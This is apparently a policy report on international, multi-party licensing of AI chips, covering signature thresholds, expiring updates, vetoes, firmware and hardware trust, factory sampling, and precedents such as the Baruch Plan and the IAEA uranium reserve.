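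All the keys could also fail at once if every authority used the same signature method and someone broke it. Forging five signatures would then be little harder than forging one, and even a five-of-five rule would give no protection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls licence forgery a key enforcement risk. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. A body that wanted independent keys would have its members sign with different methods, so that an attacker had to break several.

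### One chip's licence and every chip's rules

Besides licences for individual chips, the authorities could sign rules that apply to every chip, such as a ban on training any model above a certain size unless it has passed safety tests.

When members refuse a licence, a chip stops, whereas refusing a new rule leaves the old rules in force and the chips running. A body that mainly feared abuse would therefore require few signatures for a licence, so that a small group could not shut anyone down by refusing, and many for a rule change, so that a small group could not impose one. Aarne and Petrie's proposals follow this pattern, requiring one signature for a licence and unanimity for a new rule.

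*Resourced Authority* proposes a scheme for governing AI agents in which an agent needs a larger margin of support to start operating than to continue. A licensing body could similarly require four of five signatures for a chip's first licence and three for each renewal. Two members could then keep a new data centre from opening, but it would take three to close one already running.

Petrie and Aarne would also set different thresholds for different kinds of rule change. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a number in a settings file, within a fixed range, might take a smaller majority. A lower threshold suits settings changes because a chip can check that a number is within range, but cannot easily check whether a new program repairs a fault or quietly adds a restriction.

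These thresholds can undermine each other. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version the chip may run, so that owners have to install new rules. But if any member can sign a licence alone, it can keep writing an old version number into the licences for its own chips. It could then vote publicly for a strict rule and exempt its own laboratories from it.

An update can also change the list of signers and the number of signatures required. If three of five members can approve such an update, they can remove the other two, along with any vetoes those two held over other decisions. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but a member that has leaked its key or abused its position would then have to sign its own removal. ARCHES recommends that access to shared controls be revocable in those cases.

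### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed scheme for rule updates. A small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign each update. This prevents a coalition from using the rules against a rival, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses or pressing a leading AI developer to share its technology.

Unanimity also lets any approver block a restriction that the others consider urgent. The most risk-tolerant approver in effect decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant one. A larger group will also take longer to agree, which is a serious problem when the technology changes within months. The veto is most dangerous when a state has secretly found a way around the rules, because that state could refuse to sign the fix and remain the only one with unrestricted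 chips.

New rules have no effect if owners don't install them, so each update in the scheme expires after a set time, for example three months. A clock inside the device tracks this time, and the chip locks down if the update expires before a newer one is installed. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could quickly replace faulty ones. With a three-month limit, an owner could still delay new rules by up to three months.

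But expiry also lets an approver stop all the chips by refusing every new update until the old rules run out. Without expiry, refusing would only keep the old rules in place. The approver could threaten a shutdown to demand concessions on AI or on something unrelated, such as trade. The threat is most credible from a state that has few chips and so would lose little in a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried about a state that can already bypass the controls on its own chips, since it could disable everybody else's by withholding its signature.

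### Extensions and secret double signing

Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current update. In a group of five, one objector could still block a change to the rules, but three would have to withhold their signatures to stop the chips.

Letting any single approver extend an update would make it easy to cheat, even though a shutdown would then require all five to refuse. Suppose all five approvers learn of a new danger and sign a stricter update, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old update and loads it into a few of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists, so that approver can keep using them under the old rules while the other four follow the stricter ones.

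As with licensing, the number of approvers needed to secretly extend the old rules and the number needed to take the system hostage add up to six in a group of five. A majority rule sets both at three. In a group of three, it sets both at two, so any two approvers could threaten to shut down the third's chips, or could secretly keep following the old rules while the third obeys a new one. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome some hostage-taking, because it would give a minority leverage to demand a fair distribution of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety.

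They suggest that chips could guard against double signing by sending signed reports of the version they are running and by blocking any return to an older one. This would catch cheating in data centres that were open to checks, but a government could claim that chips it had moved to a secret site had been lost in transit.

The other defence is to keep each approver's signing key inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and would not sign two updates for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. One difficulty, which Petrie and Aarne note, is that showing that an authority has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. Each backup of the key adds another device to account for.

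### Weighted votes and blocs

When decisions require only the unanimous agreement of a few large states, smaller states have no say and little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the smaller states could act together as one approver. This would give them a collective veto, but it wouldn't protect any one of them from the others, and they would still have to agree on when to sign. If a bloc of 20 states signs by majority, 11 members can make it sign and 10 can stop it. If all 20 must agree, even the smallest member can block a rule for the whole world.

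The main alternative is to give up unanimity and let members cast different numbers of votes. Even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. Suppose two major states have three votes each, four smaller states have one each, and an update needs seven of the ten votes. Blocking an update takes 10 − 7 + 1 = 4 votes, so neither major state can do so alone. Aarne and Petrie's formula would wrongly suggest that a state with three votes has a veto, and a negotiator who relied on it would fail to secure one. If updates needed eight votes, each major state could block them, but so could any three of the smaller states together.

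Weighted voting prevents a single objector from holding up an urgent rule. It also allows a coalition to pass a rule meant to damage one member, which unanimity would prevent. States might accept that risk if none of them could tell who the target would be. But the country with the most advanced AI industry seems unlikely to be in that position, since it has an obvious reason to expect such a rule against it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to negotiate enough votes to block rules on their own. Each of those states would then have a veto, as it would under unanimity.

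### The case for accepting vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the vetoes in place, without any extension by majority. Frontier AI may affect everyone and could, in their view, endanger humanity's existence, so arguably development should continue only while every major party consents. A veto would also give states that are behind in AI bargaining power to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Aarne and Petrie do not expect these states to use the veto regularly.

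This argument depends largely on what the veto covers. An approver that can stop every chip can stop those used by hospitals and banks as well as laboratories, and may be able to extract concessions unrelated to the dangers of AI just by threatening to do so. Aarne and Petrie think vetoes would be more feasible if the devices used for research were separate from those that run finished models. An approver could then halt the development of new systems without interrupting existing services. A veto limited to new training runs of unprecedented size would be narrower still, but harder to build, because the hardware would have to detect such a run.

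Whether a majority can extend the old rules when they expire also determines which state's attitude to risk prevails. If extensions are allowed, a single risk-tolerant state can block stricter rules. Without extensions, a single cautious state can halt development. Anyone who mainly fears reckless development therefore has reason to oppose extensions, while anyone who mainly fears coercion between states has reason to allow them.

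### A baseline that no vote can remove

A baseline allowance would limit what any coalition could do, because chips with expired rules or licences would fall back on it instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. To work that way, it has to be exempt from the k-of-n rule, since k members who could change it could also abolish it.

Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computing that a baseline could protect. The first is any work on a group of chips too small to do anything very dangerous, provided the hardware can confirm that the group's outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger cluster. This would stop a coalition from censoring small AI models everywhere. The second is particular tasks that an authority has permanently approved, such as running a well-tested model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. Most chips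 that serve existing models might then need no licence.

This would make a hostage threat much weaker. If the rules expired during a dispute, a hospital could keep using an approved diagnostic model, but a company training a new frontier model would have to stop. Aarne and Petrie think that a generous baseline could make extensions unnecessary and majority voting easier to accept, because an outvoted state would still have the baseline. They still expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

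The baseline's permanence is also its main weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that if someone finds a security flaw in the baseline, nobody can fix it without the chip owners' cooperation. An approved model may turn out to be dangerous years later, and nobody can withdraw the approval. If each state could approve tasks on its own, it could exempt itself from the common rules. The level is also hard to choose, because a high baseline leaves the authorities little to control and a very low one is almost the same as having none.

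Another possible limit is a rule that restrictions may only be loosened, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. In the simplest version, updates are voluntary, so owners install only those that give them more freedom. Owners would then have no reason to fear what a future majority might impose. But the authorities could never respond to a new danger with a new restriction or make anyone install a security fix. Such a system, perhaps introduced after a serious accident, would have to start by banning all large computations except those the authorities had specifically allowed.

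## Why sharing the licence key is not enough

Voting rules, vetoes and baselines only work if the chip keeps counting signatures in the agreed way. The program that counts them is part of the firmware, and each AI chip now on sale has a single company that approves its firmware.

Suppose five governments issue licences for a chip, and each licence needs signatures from three of them. In Petrie's 2024 design, their public keys are in the firmware file. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its maker has signed this file with the firmware key, but it cannot check whether the five governments agreed to the contents. If the maker signs a new version that lists one public key instead of five, or leaves out the licence check, the chip will run it.

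The maker has to obey the law of its home country, which for most advanced AI chips is the United States. If the US government ordered the company to sign such a version of the firmware, the other four governments' signing keys would still be secure, but they would have no effect on chips running it. The claim that a government would give this order is an inference from its power over companies on its territory. Petrie considers only theft of the firmware key and employees who plant a backdoor (a hidden way around the controls).

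A government with power over the firmware key could free its own chips from the common licence or stop other countries' chips. Freeing its own is much easier, because it only has to install altered firmware in its own data centres. To stop a rival's chips, it would need the rival to install the altered firmware, which the rival could do unknowingly. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's chips, some of their main firmware usually comes bundled with the driver, the software through which a computer operates the chip. An owner who updates the driver to fix a fault could therefore also install a hidden restriction. Chips with rollback protection refuse firmware older than a stored minimum version, so if the update raised that minimum, the owner could not reinstall the old firmware.

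### Who vouches for the firmware

The other governments could have each chip produce a signed report of the firmware it is running, but on Nvidia's chips that report is only as trustworthy as Nvidia. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the procedure. Nvidia gives each chip a secret identity key during manufacture, and the chip signs its report with a second key that depends on the first. The recipient must then use Nvidia's root certificate to check that the chip is genuine, and two Nvidia online services to check that the chip's certificate is still valid and that the firmware's digital fingerprint matches an approved one.

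This protects a cloud customer against a dishonest data centre, but not against Nvidia or a government that can give Nvidia orders. Reports from the newer Blackwell generation also rely on the manufacturer's root of trust, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Other parties could take over some of this vouching. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors the factory publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the two sides establish the fingerprints by jointly simulating a correct start-up and recording the result. These steps would show that a chip runs the agreed file, but someone would still have to work out what the file does. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be harder on a proprietary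 chip than on a separate processor designed for auditing.

### From firmware to hardware

The governments could also try to take over the firmware key. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the maker's key and give someone else the power to approve firmware, and Nvidia's documentation for the H100 lists key revocation among its security features. The new key holders would then have to approve every routine firmware fix, and they would still depend on the maker to write it, because outsiders do not know the hardware well enough. They would also have to trust the permanent start-up code that checks firmware signatures, because the designer or the factory could have hidden a second key there that would defeat the transfer.

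Petrie's 2025 design fixes the issuers' public keys in the circuit, which removes the need to trust firmware. But Petrie acknowledges that outsiders' trust would depend on a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the way keys get onto the chip. The way keys get onto the chip matters most for the backup circuits he proposes in case someone breaks public-key cryptography. A trusted facility would write secret numbers, shared with the issuer, into each chip. Anyone who copied the numbers at that facility could make licences that the backup circuits would accept.

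A state that wants a secure share in licensing therefore needs a say in the firmware, the chip's design and its production. This need arises when rivals are supposed to rely on the same chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country enforcing its own export controls does not need other countries to trust the mechanism.

### Three routes to a design that rivals can trust

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard that uses existing technology. For the permanent standard, the body could review an existing design, create a new one jointly, or combine components from rival blocs that have to agree.

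Reviewing an existing security processor is the cheapest option. Petrie and Aarne estimate that analysing the candidates would take two to four person-years. But commercial designers usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and they rush to release their chips before competitors do. They also often tie the security features closely to other proprietary parts, so a government could not easily make other manufacturers copy them. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD, two leading processor makers.

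Reviewers may also be unable to see enough of a proprietary design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports a scan of an H100's control registers (internal settings that a host computer can read) with the chip's data-protection mode switched on. Nearly all of the roughly four million reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values. These may all be harmless, but outsiders cannot confirm that because Nvidia has not published what each register does.

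Open-source designs avoid this secrecy. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, published designs for security hardware. But publication may not reassure a suspicious state. Some people have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American standards, DES for encrypting data and Dual_EC_DRBG for generating random numbers. Experts anywhere could study both standards, but that did not prevent the suspicion. Whether or not it is correct, a government that takes it seriously will doubt that its own experts could find every flaw planted by a more skilled rival. China has already voiced suspicions of backdoors in Nvidia's chips.

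Petrie's 2025 design relies on random numbers to stop owners from reusing licences, so a weak random number generator would be a particular problem for it. If the generator's output repeated in a hidden pattern, anyone who knew the pattern could save old licences and reuse them. Petrie concedes that random number generators are difficult to verify, and suggests using a counter instead in some of the chip's circuits.

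States that reject every existing design could create a new one together. Each would have to justify its choices to the others, so a choice with no good technical reason would attract attention. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source processor design would take 10 to 40 person-years, which is not much by the chip industry's standards. Delay is a bigger problem, since they roughly estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

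Joint design also puts the states that the chip is meant to restrain on the design team. Petrie and Aarne describe how one state could steer the others towards a casing that is vulnerable to a particular laser attack, and warn that such flaws may be very difficult to guard against. In their companion report, however, Aarne and Petrie expect joint work to make hidden flaws much harder to introduce. That expectation seems better founded for the processor's logic, which engineers can partly check with mathematical proofs, than for the casing. Yet Aarne and Petrie think the casing may most need a new joint design, because existing casings may not be strong enough.

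If rival blocs cannot work together at all, each could build its own licence processor to a common specification, and every chip would carry both. All data would pass through the two processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If bloc A had built its processor to accept forged licences, bloc B's processor would still reject them. Each bloc would have to trust only its own processor, and other countries would have to trust only that the two blocs were not colluding.

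Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They do not think this would be fatal, but elsewhere they roughly guess that developers should have to bear at most about 5% to satisfy regulations, or 20% if the scheme has high-level support. A 10% overhead would thus need more than ordinary regulatory backing.

Duplication also gives each bloc a hidden veto. If both processors must accept a licence, either bloc can stop the chip by building a processor that rejects the licence, even if the governments have agreed that three of five votes are enough. Petrie and Aarne recognise this danger of sabotage and suggest fitting three processors that decide by majority vote, so that one faulty processor could not stop the chip alone. But two makers acting together could still override the third, so the hardware would have the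 same trade-off between abuse and obstruction as the governments' voting rule. Both blocs would also have to trust the part that compares the processors' outputs, which might require several nested casings, each from a different bloc.

Another version avoids duplication by having each bloc make the protective casings for the other's chips. Each bloc would want the casings it makes to be as strong as possible, since they would restrain its rival.

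This would not work for the licence processor, because bloc A could build in a flaw that let it restrict bloc B's chips in unexpected ways. Aarne and Petrie think a casing is safer, since bloc B can keep bloc A away from the chips once they are installed. But some of the casings they describe permanently disable the chip when they detect tampering, and a hidden timer could trigger the same response without anyone coming near it. Bloc B would be safer with casings that only show signs of tampering.

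### Watching the factories

A trusted design gives no protection if the factory builds something different. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from hostile states than tampering with finished chips, because a backdoor added during design, manufacturing or packaging can affect a whole production run.

Aarne and Petrie propose several overlapping safeguards. Cameras would monitor each factory continuously, and each major bloc would keep a representative there. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. Where possible, the machines that make licence processors would need the international body's authorisation before they could produce any other design.

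Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and each processor would go to a randomly chosen test centre. Suppose that one of five equally busy centres is corrupt and that an attacker has slipped 1,000 compromised processors into production. About 200 of them would go to the corrupt centre, and the other 800 would go to honest ones.

Testing can miss a backdoor that does nothing until it receives a particular long number, because nobody can try every number. Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, check that their tamper defences work, and compare detailed photographs of their circuits with the design.

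A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and inspectors have to destroy it to see them all. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by stripping many copies of the chip, each down to a different layer. This is expensive, and inspectors could miss a change to one layer unless they happened to strip an altered chip down to that layer. Examining only the small part of each chip that handles security would be more practical.

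Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the rules of this oversight. The most dangerous attackers are the member states, which would know the rules anyway, so secrecy would mainly hinder independent critics. The two also propose paying outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to test the production process by trying to corrupt it.

### What a random sample can catch

If inspectors select each device with probability p, and an attacker has slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

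1 − (1 − p)^n.

Aarne and Petrie suggest inspecting one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of inspecting at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (They describe this formula as the chance that no compromised device is sampled, but they use the result correctly.)

To save money, they would allow inspectors to photograph the circuits of only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors photographed one in ten of those, and only a photograph could reveal the backdoor, the effective sampling rate would fall to one device in 10,000. The table assumes that inspectors always recognise a compromised device when they examine it fully.

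| Compromised devices | Chance of detection, 1 in 1,000 examined fully | Chance of detection, 1 in 10,000 examined fully |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

The sample therefore protects well against an attacker who needs many chips, for example to train a large model in secret, but poorly against one who needs only a few. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. To catch a batch of 100 compromised chips with 95% probability, inspectors would have to examine about 3% of all devices. In a production run of one million, that would mean destroying nearly 30,000 chips instead of 1,000.

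Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, which would make small batches of compromised chips much less useful to an attacker. Suppose an attacker wants 1,000 compromised chips to reach one country, and that country buys 5% of the production run. The attacker would have to compromise about 20,000 chips. If one in every 1,000 devices were fully examined, the chance of escaping detection would be about two in a billion. Even if only one in 10,000 were examined, the chance would be only 14%.

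But sampling can only find differences between a chip and its design. If the flaw is in the design itself, every chip in the sample will match the design, and the inspectors will find nothing wrong.

### Which of these steps exist

The parts already in commercial use, signed firmware and signed reports, are the ones that leave control with the chip maker. Ansari's ratings from April 2026 show how far the rest has come:

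| Step | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of factories and data centres | Usable now |
| Monitoring of chip factories and limits on their equipment | Usable now |
| Full production controls and a registry of chips | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Off-switches in hardware, and flexHEGs | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Control by several parties' signatures | Speculative; no prototype |

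Shared licensing belongs in the last row. The unsolved problems Ansari lists include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one fails to respond.

The high rating for inspection may also make factory oversight look more advanced than it is, because counting chips is much easier than finding an altered circuit. Ansari cites an AI auditing framework whose most demanding level includes destructive tests on hardware samples. The framework's developers say this level is not yet feasible.

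Plans for international agreements have mostly focused on the easier task. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six would track chip production but only three would inspect factories. Both measures are meant to ensure that new chips end up in monitored data centres. Three of the eight proposals include offline licensing, but the comparison lists no factory inspections for one of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production monitoring feasible because so few factories make advanced chips, but they do not assess whether governments would accept it.

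Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most verification methods needed years of research, and Ansari's ratings suggest that this is still true of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often make up for missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this approach. Its executive council could disable chips remotely, but owners would have to switch off any chips that the available methods could not show to be free of prohibited work, and inspectors or other approved checks would confirm that those chips stayed off. Inspectors can check this whoever holds the firmware key, as long as the host state lets them in.

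## Proposals and precedents for an international licensing body

No international body licenses AI chips, and nobody has published a complete plan for one. Several proposals would have states share some control over the supply or use of chips. They differ in what they would license, and most leave open who would sign.

### What the proposals would license

Scher and Thiergart list shared export controls among the ways to support an AI agreement. Members would keep a common list of countries that may not receive AI chips or their main components, or a list of those that may. An exporter would in effect need a licence from an international authority. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be feasible within two years, sooner than most hardware controls, but an export licence would have no effect on a chip after delivery. They also warn that it is hard to make such an agreement survive if a member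 later decides to break it.

Scher and Thiergart's report considers chip licences separately. A regulator could renew a chip's licence if, for example, snapshots of the chip's memory matched the work its owner had declared. It could even require approval for every job. The report suggests that an international regulator with such powers might not need to know where the chips are. But it does not cover collective decision-making, enforcement or withdrawal, so the regulator's membership and voting rule are undefined.

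*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes chip licences part of a larger system, which it compares to taxation. A tax code sets in advance what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. A chip licence resembles withholding because it prevents a forbidden training run instead of punishing it later.

Quotas on computing would be part of the code, and either a national regulator or a treaty body could set them. With national quotas, each government would decide how much its own laboratories may compute, and states might share little more than a hardware standard. A treaty body would have to negotiate how to divide computing between rivals, much as countries do with fishing quotas. The paper leaves the diplomatic and institutional groundwork to others, including the question of who would hold the signing key.

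*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that supply advanced chips. An International AI Agency would write safety and security standards and check whether countries follow them. The supplier states would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. The agreement is modeled on nuclear trade, in which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may supply nuclear material to other countries only under safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

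Belfield would build the agreement in stages, starting with a chip registry that could rely on reports from just six companies. A later stage would, in effect, license the chips. A small processor on each chip would need a continually renewed, digitally signed certificate from a "counterparty", and without it the chip would slow down or stop. Belfield does not say who the counterparty would be. It could be the agency, the exporting state or the chip maker, which would have very different reasons to refuse a certificate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) does not identify the licensor either. Its chips report to a "trusted authority" and disable themselves if somebody moves them without permission or their licence expires.

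*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty draft discussed earlier, proposes the most detailed institutions. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation that also published Scher and Thiergart's report. Any state could join, but an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under a director-general would run it day to day.

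The draft requires permission for shipments and training runs, not for each chip's continued operation. Members would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for its approval. It would normally approve transfers between members and refuse transfers to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment, which could supply a country with chips for many years, would need the council's consent even between members. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

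These plans also differ on Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced AI chips. Belfield counts it among the supplier states whose active participation the agreement needs. The treaty draft, which puts China on its council, would instead have Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections. As a precedent, the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is outside the NPT.

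### When the members disagree

Under the treaty draft, the council can take positive action only by consensus. A training run therefore doesn't start if the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about it. But the consensus rule also weakens enforcement, because either government can block a surprise inspection of its own data centres.

The same rule would presumably apply to the council's power to disable chips remotely. China and the United States could then each block the shutdown of their own chips, so the council could use this power against any country except the two that lead in AI. To restrain each other, those two would have to rely on their own intelligence services, on sanctions and, as a last resort, on sabotage or military force, which the draft explicitly allows.

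A chip licence that needed both signatures would remove this protection, because either government could stop the other's chips by not signing. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. The equivalent for chip licences is to stop a chip only if several members refuse to sign.

The draft's notes mention such licences as an option for dealing with countries that leave. New chips would need continuing approval from several parties, which could withhold it if the owner's country withdrew. Other options are mutual kill switches and placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. The draft adopts none of these. Instead, a departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment.

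That procedure depends on the country cooperating while it is leaving. North Korea withdrew from the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Chip licences would need less cooperation, since the departing country's chips would stop working when their allowances ran out. But licensing would not prevent the country from making chips that need no licence in its own factories.

The draft also has the clearest procedure for complaints. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaint goes to the council. A small country refused a shipment would therefore be appealing to two governments that already have a veto over the technical body. If either of them were accused, it could block a finding against itself.

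Even five days may be too slow for chip licences. An owner with 18-day licences could wait for a ruling, but an owner with daily licences would have idle chips before the other side had to reply. A licensing body would need either much faster appeals or temporary licences that keep chips running during an appeal.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | What needs permission | Review of refusals | Withdrawal |
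|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Not fixed; written mainly with the United States and China in mind | An undefined international authority | Chip exports; possibly chips or single jobs | Not covered | Not covered |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Global; details left to other work | A national regulator or treaty body | Computing above a set limit | Left to other work | Left to other work |
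| Belfield | Supplier states and compliant importers | An international agency judges compliance; the issuer of certificates is undefined | Large chip imports; later, continued operation | Members can reassess a country that comes into compliance | No new advanced chips |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Any state; the United States and China on the council | A technical body, subject to either country's veto | Chip transfers and medium-sized training runs | The council | 12 months' notice; large groups of chips surrendered or disabled |

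An international body may not be worthwhile for every part of chip licensing. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas by asking whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can avoid rules by moving to laxer countries, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether rules need to be compatible. It finds strong benefits from international oversight of companies that provide computing power, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. A chip licence belongs to both areas because it accompanies an exported chip and is then used to oversee whoever runs it. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against a joint export office, like Scher and Thiergart's, than against shared licensing of chips in use.

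### The missing chips problem

Inspectors who check a data centre against its register will eventually find chips missing. The government responsible may say that thieves took them, or that a contractor scrapped some broken ones without keeping records. Its rivals cannot tell whether this is true or the chips are in a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect lost AI chips to be hard to find, because from a distance they look much like other computers.

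Even a modest loss could matter. The treaty draft estimates that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, its limit for a training run. If a larger group worked equally efficiently, 10,000 missing H100s would take

730 days × 16 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.2 days.

Once the government reports the loss, the issuer can disable the chips by not renewing their licences, so the rivals would not have to find the chips. This works whether thieves or the government itself has them. Aarne and Petrie suggest a general rule of disabling any chip that is not where its owner registered it.

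How much the rivals gain depends on how many licences the missing chips already hold. With one 18-day licence in use and four in reserve, as in the earlier example, the 10,000 chips could run for another 90 days, enough to reach about 77 times the draft's limit. If each chip held only one day's allowance and no reserve, the whole batch would fall just short of the limit. An agreement that relied on this remedy would need very short licences, or strict limits on how many an owner could store.

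The rivals would also want proof that nobody was secretly renewing the licences, and a government that licensed its own chips would struggle to provide it. An international issuer could number its licences in sequence, as suggested for rule updates, and let members examine the full series. A licence for a missing chip would then show up as either an entry or a gap in the numbers.

Joint signing would give stronger proof. If every licence needed the rival's signature, the rival would know what it had signed without having to trust anybody's records. However, by refusing to sign, it could also stop chips that were never missing.

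A determined owner might move chips without reporting them lost. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key that identifies a chip. An owner could load the extracted keys into cheap devices in a declared data centre and move the real chips elsewhere. The devices would answer location checks and request licences, which the owner would forward to the hidden chips. Inspectors could discover this by opening the servers, so licences would reduce the need for inspections but not end it.

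Licensing also does nothing about chips that never had the mechanism. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that millions of AI-relevant chips already existed, and they knew of no central system for tracking them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most existing chips because a fairly small number of multinational companies own them, but they note that governments might pressure companies to falsify their records.

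### The Baruch Plan

States have tried before to put a dangerous technology under common control. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, beginning with the raw materials, and would have the power to "control, inspect, and license all other atomic activities".

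The plan went much further than any of the chip proposals, none of which would give an international body ownership of the chips. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American government study published that March, had argued that international ownership was necessary because inspectors could not keep the peace while rival governments ran their own uranium plants. States would do only the less dangerous work, under licence, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was operating.

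Baruch also insisted that violators be punished. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto action against itself, and Baruch told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months. He rejected any weakening of the veto. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

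Members of the Security Council have to agree before they can punish anyone, so a veto protects the accused. A veto in a chip licensing body would instead harm the accused, because their chips would stop running unless members agreed to keep licensing them. Baruch would probably have supported this, since violators could be punished without a vote.

But it would hardly have satisfied the Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted in any such body. A state in that position would want a guarantee that its chips could keep running, such as a baseline allowance the other members could not remove.

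The two sides also disagreed about who should act first, because the Soviet Union was to accept international control while the United States still had its bombs. Shared chip licensing could produce a similar dispute if other states had to rely on licensed chips while an American company still held the firmware key. Those states might demand that the company give up the key first, and the United States might refuse until it had seen the shared system work.

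Chips differ most from uranium in what a state would gain by seizing them. A country that took over an international uranium plant would have had both the plant and the uranium. The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that no seizure would give one state a decisive lead. A country that seized licensed chips could use them only until their allowances ran out, unless it could remove the licence check. An international body could therefore leave the chips in national or private hands, and states would have to give up less than under Baruch's plan.

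### The IAEA's uranium bank

Countries that buy nuclear fuel, like chip buyers, may fear being cut off, and the IAEA already runs a small shared supply to address this. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, and few countries produce it. A country that fears a political cut-off may want its own enrichment plant, but such a plant can also make material for bombs. In December 2010 the agency's Board of Governors approved a last-resort reserve of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power stations. The reserve, in Kazakhstan, has held about 90 tonnes since 2019, roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

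The Board set the conditions for using it in advance:

- The country's fuel supply has been disrupted, and it cannot buy replacement fuel commercially or from another government.
- It has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards.
- The agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the Board is not considering any safeguards problem there.

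The agency's director general decides whether a country meets these conditions and can then supply the uranium under a standard agreement, without a new Board vote. The country pays the market price in advance. Kazakhstan hosts the uranium but does not choose who receives it. Countries share only the reserve and keep their reactors, commercial contracts and right to enrich uranium. The Board confirmed that right because some developing countries suspected the scheme was meant to take it away.

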